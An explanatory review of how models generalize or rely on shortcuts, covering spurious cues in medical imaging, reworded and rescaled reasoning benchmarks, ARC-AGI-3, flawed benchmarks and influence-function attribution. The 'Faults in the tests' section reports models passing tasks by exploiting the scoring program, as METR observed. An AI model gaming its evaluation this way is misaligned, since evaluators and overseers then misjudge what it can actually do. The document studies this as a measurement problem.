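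Accuracy on new data often rises with accuracy on familiar data, and some researchers took this as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that when this relationship is strong, the new data instead lack the kind of change that would penalize a model for using a misleading cue. Such a test cannot measure the benefit of removing the cue. This could also explain why special training methods such as IRM seldom beat ordinary training on the standard tests.

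Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the standard test sets for images on which better models do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset of a given size on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with accuracy on familiar data. The table lists the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

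| Task | OOD examples | Largest reversing subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormality or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

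For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. An average can hide such a reversal when a model's gains on some images are larger than its losses on others. If one model scores 2 points lower than another on 77 percent of the images but 20 points higher on the rest, its overall score is about 3 points higher.

An algorithm that picks images to produce a negative correlation will often find one by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. For chest X-rays, the correlation was still negative when the two groups shared no type of network, though its strength differed. The difficulty of the images does not explain this result either, since the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong.

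It is less certain that misleading cues caused all these reversals. The X-rays came from different collections, and if doctors at the new hospital labelled borderline cases by a different convention, a model that had learned the old one more accurately would make more errors on them. The subset with the reversal contained more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68 percent, against 61 percent overall), but this does not show which feature misled the models. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the positive correlation is often an artifact of aggregation, but in the published abstract they say only that it "can be".

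### Cues in medical images

Researchers have identified specific cues that some medical classifiers rely on. In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays performed unevenly across hospitals. Delzer and Bender describe a pneumonia network that relied on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common the disease was there. Ye and colleagues mention metal tokens in the scans as the cue. Other networks based their cancer predictions on the staining patterns of a particular laboratory.

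A classifier can perform better than chance on X-rays from several hospitals by recognizing only which hospital each image came from. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 30 percent of patients at the first have pneumonia but only 2 percent at the second. A common measure for medical classifiers is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counted as half. A network that gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data. Within either hospital its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

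Treatment can also leave a cue. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on later X-rays. If 80 percent of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain, a network that detects only drains finds 80 percent of the cases. It misses the untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful.

### Infrared images of tissue

A network can also fail to use most of the information in its images. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged the same slices of prostate tissue in two ways. They took colour photographs of the stained tissue, the usual method in pathology, and infrared images of how strongly each point absorbed ten wavelengths, which depends on its proteins, fats and other molecules. They trained the same type of network on each kind of image to detect tumours and tested it on new patients.

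Test accuracy was 83.9 percent with the stained images and 76.4 percent with the infrared ones. The margins of error for accuracy overlap, but those for AUROC (0.908 against 0.830) do not. To check whether the infrared images lacked the necessary information, the researchers trained another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on these reached 83.2 percent accuracy. The infrared images therefore contained the information, although the converter also learned from real stained images.

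The researchers then removed all spatial detail by reducing each image to its average colour or spectrum, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points on stained images but by less than half a point on infrared images. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail gave the same answer for 84 percent of the test images. Oh and colleagues attribute the infrared results to simplicity bias, since the average spectrum indicates a tumour fairly well and is much easier to learn than cell shapes. Several methods designed to make networks more robust did not solve the problem.

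Tumours differ chemically from healthy tissue, so the average spectrum is not obviously a spurious cue. But a network that ignores shape has nothing else to use when the chemistry is ambiguous. Without the stained images for comparison, 76 percent could have seemed acceptable.

### Why the line does not identify a model's method

Accuracy on the line describes a group of models, and it can hold even when all of them rely on a misleading cue. In an invented example, the cue agrees with the right answer in 95 percent of familiar images and 80 percent of new ones. Models A and B depend heavily on the cue, and model C ignores it.

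| Model | Accuracy where cue agrees | Accuracy where cue conflicts | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 34% | 91% | 82% |
| B | 98% | 38% | 95% | 86% |
| C | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Researchers who trained only models like A and B would find that models with higher accuracy on familiar images also had higher accuracy on new ones. B does better than A on everything, including the conflicting cases, but still gets most of those cases wrong. Researchers would have reason to suspect a weakness in A and B only if they saw a model like C, which lies above the line, and ordinary training may never produce one.

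C may be above the line because it learned the core feature or because it uses a second cue that happened to stay reliable in the new images, and its position does not show which. To find out whether a model relies on a particular cue, a tester has to change only that cue, for example by erasing the hospital's marker from an X-ray, and see whether the model's answer changes.

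## Language models tested on altered and unfamiliar problems

Developers of large language models rarely publish their full training data, so outside testers cannot know which problems it contains. The data may include the questions and answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare models. Researchers call this contamination, and it allows a model to reproduce an answer that it could not work out. Testers therefore alter the problems, or write new ones, and measure how far accuracy falls.

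| Change | Example | Why accuracy could fall without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems of the same kind | A newly written school mathematics test | The new problems are harder |
| New names and numbers | 347 ceramic blanks instead of 16 eggs | The arithmetic is harder |
| Changed rules | Addition in base 9 | The model misreads the instruction |
| Greater size | Ten disks instead of five in a puzzle | Small slips accumulate, or the answer gets too long |
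| A wholly new task | A game without instructions | The model loses track of earlier moves |

The size of a drop in accuracy is not enough to distinguish these causes from a shortcut. It helps to know whether all models lose accuracy or only some, where in a solution the mistakes occur, and whether the model succeeds once a particular difficulty is removed. A steady score is also ambiguous, because a shortcut may still work on the altered problem, or that problem may also be in the training data.

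### Fresh problems and new numbers

GSM8K is a widely used collection of school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set written to match its style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 13 percent lower on the new problems, and models of the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Frontier models, the most capable of the time, lost little. Harder problems should have lowered the frontier models' scores too, so a difference in difficulty explains these results less well than it might explain those of Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the ImageNet test and found that every classifier lost accuracy.

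Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had memorized part of it. The relationship was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.32). Zhang and colleagues note that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on GSM8K. Either practice would fit a model to the benchmark even if the test problems were never in its training data. Many of the models with the largest drops could still solve new problems, so they had some real ability, though less than their GSM8K scores suggested.

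*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. All the models tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit was small, lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent. School problems seldom contain useless numbers, so the rule "use every number given" works on most of them. This rule is a shortcut in the strict sense because it depends on how people write such problems.

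Models from 2025 handle new stories and numbers better, as long as the numbers stay moderate. Barman and colleagues had models apply their formula for one problem to a second problem. Much larger numbers lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on this test from 86.9 to 43.5 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 72.0 to 30.4 percent. Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, solved only 2.3 percent of the problems with the largest numbers.

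The separate scores for each step show that Qwen3-32B identified the structure of most problems but often made mistakes in the calculation when the numbers were largest. It wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. Using these formulas, it got 181 of the second problems right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the largest ones. From the final answers alone, someone could have concluded that the model relied on familiar numbers to recognize the problem.

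Some models did worse at writing a formula than at finding a numerical answer. On 190 problems that needed only addition or subtraction, Qwen3-8B scored 25.3 percentage points lower when it had to give a formula instead of a number. Five worked examples in the prompt reduced this gap to 15.3 points, so part of it probably came from unfamiliarity with the required form. Barman and colleagues told the models which letter stood for which quantity, so the study did not test whether the models could choose the relevant quantities themselves.

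Another test changes only the wording of a request. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, varied politeness, spacing, punctuation and length in questions to eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared each new response with the response to the original question. For one measure of change, the instability of a question is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n}\Delta_v^2},$$

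where $\Delta_v$ is the change under variation $v$, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. No model was stable on every measure, and which model looked best depended on the dataset.

Stability differs from generalization in the sense of correct performance on new cases, since a model that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly stable. Expressing the same correct answer in new words would also count as instability when measured by word overlap, though less so when measured by meaning. The results show that wording still affects what recent models write, but they do not show how often it makes them wrong.

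### Changed rules and rare answers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) kept familiar tasks but changed an assumption behind them. One task was to add in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 47 + 25 is then 73, because 7 + 5 is one nine with 3 left over. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new assumption. Models such as GPT-4 did better than chance on many of the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. They had evidently learned something that carried over to the new rules, but also habits that worked only under the usual ones.

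*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2024) kept the rule fixed and varied how probable the correct answer was as text. GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It was right 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely word sequence and 13 percent when the answer was an unlikely one. Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, so a program that followed the rule would do equally well. A system that is unsure of some letters can improve its guesses by favouring probable sentences, but this causes errors when the true message is improbable.

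McCoy's group later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The group found that o1 did much better on rare versions of tasks but still scored higher when the answer was probable. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* mentions a medical study in which two models from early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also failed on slightly reworded questions.

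An invented word can test whether a learner applies a grammatical rule rather than recalls how the word is used. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small language models the verb "blorked" from active sentences such as "The … has always blorked the …". One group of four nouns could fill the first gap, and another group could fill the second. The study then tested them on passive sentences, "The … has always been blorked by the …", in which the two groups swap places.

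In the first experiment, the invented verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, a pattern that fits no existing English verb. People applied what they had learned to passive sentences, and a statistical comparison favoured the view that the change of voice made no difference to them. All the models did worse on passive sentences. They failed again when buildings "blorked" vehicles, a pattern similar to that of rare verbs such as "shelter". They succeeded only when the nouns suggested a common verb, as when people "blorked" drinks.

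The models may have a passive rule that works only for verbs they can assign a meaning to, which is how Wilson and Frank interpret the result. But the models learned the verb by fine-tuning, and the failure may be related to the reversal curse, which largely disappears when the facts are in the prompt. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion weights, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do with a new verb in a conversation.

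### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the upper $n-1$ disks out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. The number of moves is therefore one more than twice the number needed for $n-1$ disks, which gives $2^n-1$.

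The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of actors and agents across a river. An actor may not be near another actor's agent unless their own is present. A program checked every move. The researchers ran each puzzle 25 times per model and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

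*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, raised several objections. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. Listing all 32,767 moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop early to keep the answer short. They were also told to find the shortest solution to the block puzzle, which can be very hard, although the checking program accepted any valid solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

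In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable river puzzles and all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because accuracy had already collapsed at seven or eight disks. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. The first illegal move typically came around move 40, too early for a lack of space to explain it.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the only problem. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting nearer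 to the solution.

In contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of the solvable river puzzles, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of people or moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earlier been unable to solve the river puzzle even with three pairs, but Gemini's results show that this was not a limit shared by all reasoning models.

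### Does a sudden collapse mean that the rule is missing?

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is $p^{2^n-1}$. Even occasional mistakes therefore look like a collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of disks.

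| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, overlook this when they interpret their results. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and report that accuracy often drops by more than 50 percent beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that accuracy should decline gradually if a model reasons by an algorithm, and that an abrupt decline points to heuristics. But they give the same formula for Hanoi, which predicts an abrupt decline even for a model that follows the right procedure with occasional mistakes. They also define the point of collapse as the size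 where accuracy falls most steeply, and even a gradual decline has such a point.

A constant error rate per move does not fully explain the Apple results either. A first mistake around move 40 suggests that roughly one move in 40 was wrong. At that rate, the models would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The error rate per move therefore increased with the size of the puzzle, as one would expect if the model had been trained on many solutions to small puzzles or tracked positions less accurately in larger ones.

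Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated errors as the cause of the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable next token. The model still collapsed, and did so slightly earlier in the Hanoi puzzle. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. A model's most probable move can still be wrong, so errors can still accumulate.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested more recent models on a task they were unlikely to have seen before. The task is to reconstruct a hidden formula with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1. The formula combines many terms by exclusive or, and each term multiplies three of twelve input digits. The model is given the first $g$ terms and must find the next one from 32 examples. In each example, switches turn on about half of the known terms. The model must compute their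 combined value and remove it from the output to get the value of the unknown term. It then looks for the three digits whose product matches that value in all 32 examples. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

The number of examples stays the same as $g$ grows, so finding the new term should get no harder once the known terms are accounted for. Only the routine calculation gets longer. The table shows correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code.

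| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Without code, the models had to evaluate about 240 products at the smallest size and about 2,000 at the middle one. Opus solved six of the ten smallest problems. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, it would be expected to solve about 1 in 100 at the middle size, which is close to the 3 in 100 it solved. Sol fits this account less well. It solved all ten small problems, but a constant error rate that gave 3 percent success at the middle size would have let it solve only about two thirds of them. With so few small problems, neither comparison is precise.

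The success with code shows that both models could state a correct general procedure for a task with random formulas. Writing a Hanoi program is weaker evidence of this ability, since that program appears in many textbooks. Smaller models gained little from a correct procedure when they could not run it. After two Qwen3 models had solved a problem with a program, Koplow and colleagues left the program in view, switched off code execution and gave them the next problem. Both models then did no better than chance. Shojaee and colleagues likewise found that supplying the Hanoi procedure did not help.

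Whether a model should be allowed to use code depends on what the test is meant to measure. Shojaee and colleagues exclude code because they want to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself. A model that fails without code cannot reliably apply the rule by writing text alone, but it may still have learned the rule.

Sceptics drew a stronger conclusion from the Apple study. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* took it as further evidence that language models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus points to a review that catalogues many such failures. The catalogue shows that failures exist, but not how common they are or whether newer models share them. Models have since done well on difficult problems of other kinds. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*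 (2026) discusses the Apple critique alongside gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a well-known open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. It is hard to explain these successes as recall of stored solutions, but they do not show that the models' methods are reliable for problems of every length.

### Learning a new task: ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns tasks that it has not practised. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and a new grid. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls and the aim. At least two people without special training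 solved each of the 135 games.

A high score on ARC-AGI-1 did not guarantee a high score on the interactive games in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, but its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an initial score of 0.37 percent for a preview version of that model on the games. Exploring a game over many turns requires abilities that the static grids in ARC-AGI-1 do not test, so the gap alone does not show that the earlier score was misleading.

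In spring 2026 the foundation examined 160 runs by two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the reasoning the models wrote down. The foundation found three recurring errors, according to The Decoder. One was that the models identified the effects of single actions but did not combine them into a plan. In one game, Opus identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but not that it had to line up the container before pouring. Another was that the models confused new games with old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks.

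The third error resembles a shortcut learned within a single game. Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while assuming that a click would teleport its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level's layout let the wrong theory succeed, so solving the level did not show which explanation was correct. Opus tested neither explanation and kept its theory on the second level, where it failed.

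Two models made these errors, and later models scored far higher. The table gives the foundation's verified results, including those in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The harness is the software that passes the game to the model and manages its record of earlier turns.

| Model | When | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March release | 0.50% |
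| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 3 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 3 | 99.9% |

The last two results come from the same model on the same day. The Provider Adapter harness uses methods designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. The foundation treats the Standard score as the fair comparison with other models. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from a better grasp of unfamiliar rules in the model's weights. It suggests that a large part of Astra's remaining failures on the Standard harness came from difficulty handling a long record of moves, as some of the failures in spring may have.

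The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent shows that language models can learn such games, but not how the newer models improved. They may have become better at exploring and testing theories in general. Their developers may also have trained them on many similar games, which would make the test more familiar even if the exact games stayed hidden. Either change would improve results on new games of the same design, so scores alone cannot distinguish between them.

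However, practice on thousands of varied games could also produce a general method of exploration, much as training on enough different functions produced a general method in the networks of Raventós and colleagues. We would still not know how wide a range of tasks the exploration method worked on. A better test would use tasks of a new design, made after the model's training had ended, and compare the gain there with the gain on ARC-AGI-3. The spring analysis also suggests measuring whether a model checks why its first success worked before it applies the same theory to the next level.

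### Faults in the tests

A benchmark can also mislead if its answers or scoring are wrong. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair faults in real software and uses automatic tests to check the repairs. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed (27.6 percent of the set) and found that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rates the benchmark "Flawed".

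Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. At least 82 problems, about 16 percent of the set, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected a model's solutions to all of those problems, the model would score at most about 84 percent even if it repaired every program correctly. A higher score might then be a sign of contamination, because a model that has memorized the original repair can reproduce details that the tests require but that are missing from the problem description.

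Models can also exploit the scoring. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In its June 2026 post on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the result depended on how it counted cheating, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks properly and passes three others by exploiting the scoring program. Its success rate is 70 percent if the evaluator counts those three as successes, 40 percent if it counts them as failures, and 57 percent if it leaves them out.

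None of these figures reliably measures the model's ability. The model might have solved some of the three tasks properly if the trick had not been available, so counting them all as failures may underestimate its ability, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. The evaluator would have to close the loophole and rerun those tasks to find out what the model can do.

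## Tracing a model's answers to its training data

Training data attribution tries to identify the training examples that made a model's answer more likely. These examples can provide evidence of whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out by a general method. When a model answers a sum, for instance, it was probably recalling the answer if the examples are documents containing that sum, and probably using something more general if they are documents that work through other sums.

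The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. This takes a full training run per example, which is far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model, without retraining.

### Influence functions

Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss on $N$ examples. Adding an extra copy of one example $z$ changes the loss slightly, so the minimum moves. It moves less if the loss curves steeply around that point. For a single weight, the shift is the slope of the loss on $z$ divided by the curvature and by $N$, in the direction that lowers the loss on $z$.

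If a model predicts the same number for every case and its loss is half the squared error, its best prediction is the average of its training examples. Suppose 100 examples average 5 and another example of 15 is added. At a prediction of 5, the new example's loss has a slope of −10, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. Dividing the slope by the curvature and by the number of examples, then reversing the sign, gives an estimated shift of 0.1. The average actually rises by about 0.099.

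With many weights, the Hessian $H$ replaces the curvature. It is a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the division. The estimated increase in the log-probability of an answer $q$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\nabla L$ lists its slopes with respect to all the weights. The value is high when the shift that $z$ causes also lowers the loss on $q$.

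For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian $H$ has about $2.7\times10^{21}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers. It builds each layer's curvature mainly from two small matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have 2 million entries in total, while that layer's part of $H$ has a trillion.

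The formula also assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large networks usually have many equally good settings of the weights, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Researchers can make the matrix invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, but the estimate then describes how the finished model would adjust to an example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this adjustment, not against full retraining, and expect the estimates to miss events such as the formation of a new circuit.

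*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to approximation errors, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and changes in weights that need not produce corresponding changes in behaviour. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results. Removing influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining a model lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. Influence scores are therefore informative in some settings, but a single high score is weak evidence that a document caused an answer.

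### More abstract influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared which training passages influenced four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. One question was about a girl who sold hair clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a highly influential passage came from a court case about clips that were supposed to secure an elevator. For the largest, a highly influential passage contained a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of girls. When two questions were translated into Korean and Turkish, English passages had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers, but their influence grew with model size.

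The passages are selected examples. The researchers searched only part of the training data and usually skipped passages whose influence came from just a few tokens. Many of the answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, so the scores do not explain why that assistant gave those answers.

For famous quotations, the most influential passages always contained the quotation itself, which shows that the method can detect clear copying. The researchers found none in the assistant's ordinary answers. Many passages influenced these answers, and no single passage dominated.

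Passages that mentioned the first president of the United States before George Washington made the model more likely to answer "George Washington", but passages with the key phrases in the reverse order had almost no influence. Berglund and colleagues found the same limit, known as the reversal curse, by fine-tuning models on invented facts. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement strengthens both findings.

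### Procedures and facts

Ruis and colleagues asked whether models solve mathematics problems by retrieving answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and gave each 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model got two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one got linear equations, and both had to calculate the slopes of lines. Each model could solve at least 80 percent of the types of problems it was given. For every question, they estimated the influence of 5 million training documents, which totaled about 2.5 billion tokens.

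In three of the four combinations of model and task, documents that influenced one reasoning question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type, even though the numbers differed. For example, a document that gives the slope between two points as $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$ helps with any pair of points. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, since a page about Mount Everest does not help a model answer when a library opened. Similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, so similar wording cannot explain the whole effect.

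The researchers then looked for the answers themselves among the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Questions whose answer appeared in the top 500 | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For the 20 questions about slopes, documents showing the method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents when they reason, and depend on more specific documents when they recall facts.

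The missing answers are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because an answer cannot rank highly unless the sample contains it. When the researchers searched part of the sample, they found low-ranking documents with intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. For slopes and linear equations combined, they found only three intermediate results. The correlations and the documents that show the method are better evidence for the conclusion.

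The models may also have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They did not examine fine-tuning data, and they accept that models can still retrieve answers from contaminated data. The study covers simple mathematics and shows that procedures carry over to new numbers, but not that they carry over to new types of problem.

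*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changed the training data directly. It trained models on abstract, structured sequences before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and reports that this improved the later training. These sequences differ from the instructions that Ruis's team found, but the result supports the broader idea that models can learn reusable operations separately from facts.

### Do the methods find the right examples?

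In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions on small models whose training data they controlled. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences had evidently mattered. For each item, they checked how many of the ten sentences that the influence functions ranked as most influential had the property.

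In the largest model, the share reached 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30 percent for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For reflexives, simple word matching found only sentences of the right kind. But many of the other influential sentences were related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, also shows that "boy" goes with a masculine pronoun. A method can therefore score badly on such a test because it finds useful evidence that the researchers did not count.

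Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers removed sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The filter may have missed some references, or the model may have reached the answers from related facts and general expectations. Even for facts that did depend on the removed sentences, only 19 percent of the most influential sentences mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned one.

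*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) examines another difficulty, which is repetition in the training data. If a hundred documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from all of them together. A score for an individual document can then be accurate but misleading about where the knowledge came from.

Other recent methods measure influence differently. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to measure influence on a chosen behaviour, not just on the probability of one text. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains a model slightly towards and slightly away from its own answer, then ranks training examples by how much their loss changes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*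 (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view. The most direct check is still to change the data and retrain. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does this by deleting, repeating or rewriting the examples that influence functions select.

### How much a model can store

A model can memorize only as much as its weights can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) using random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so describing it took $64\times 11=704$ bits. If a trained model's predictions shorten the description to 4 bits, the model has stored 700 bits about the sequence.

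The total stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight, however many sequences the researchers added. At that rate, a model with a million weights can store about 5,100 such sequences. Doubling the number of bits used for each weight raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

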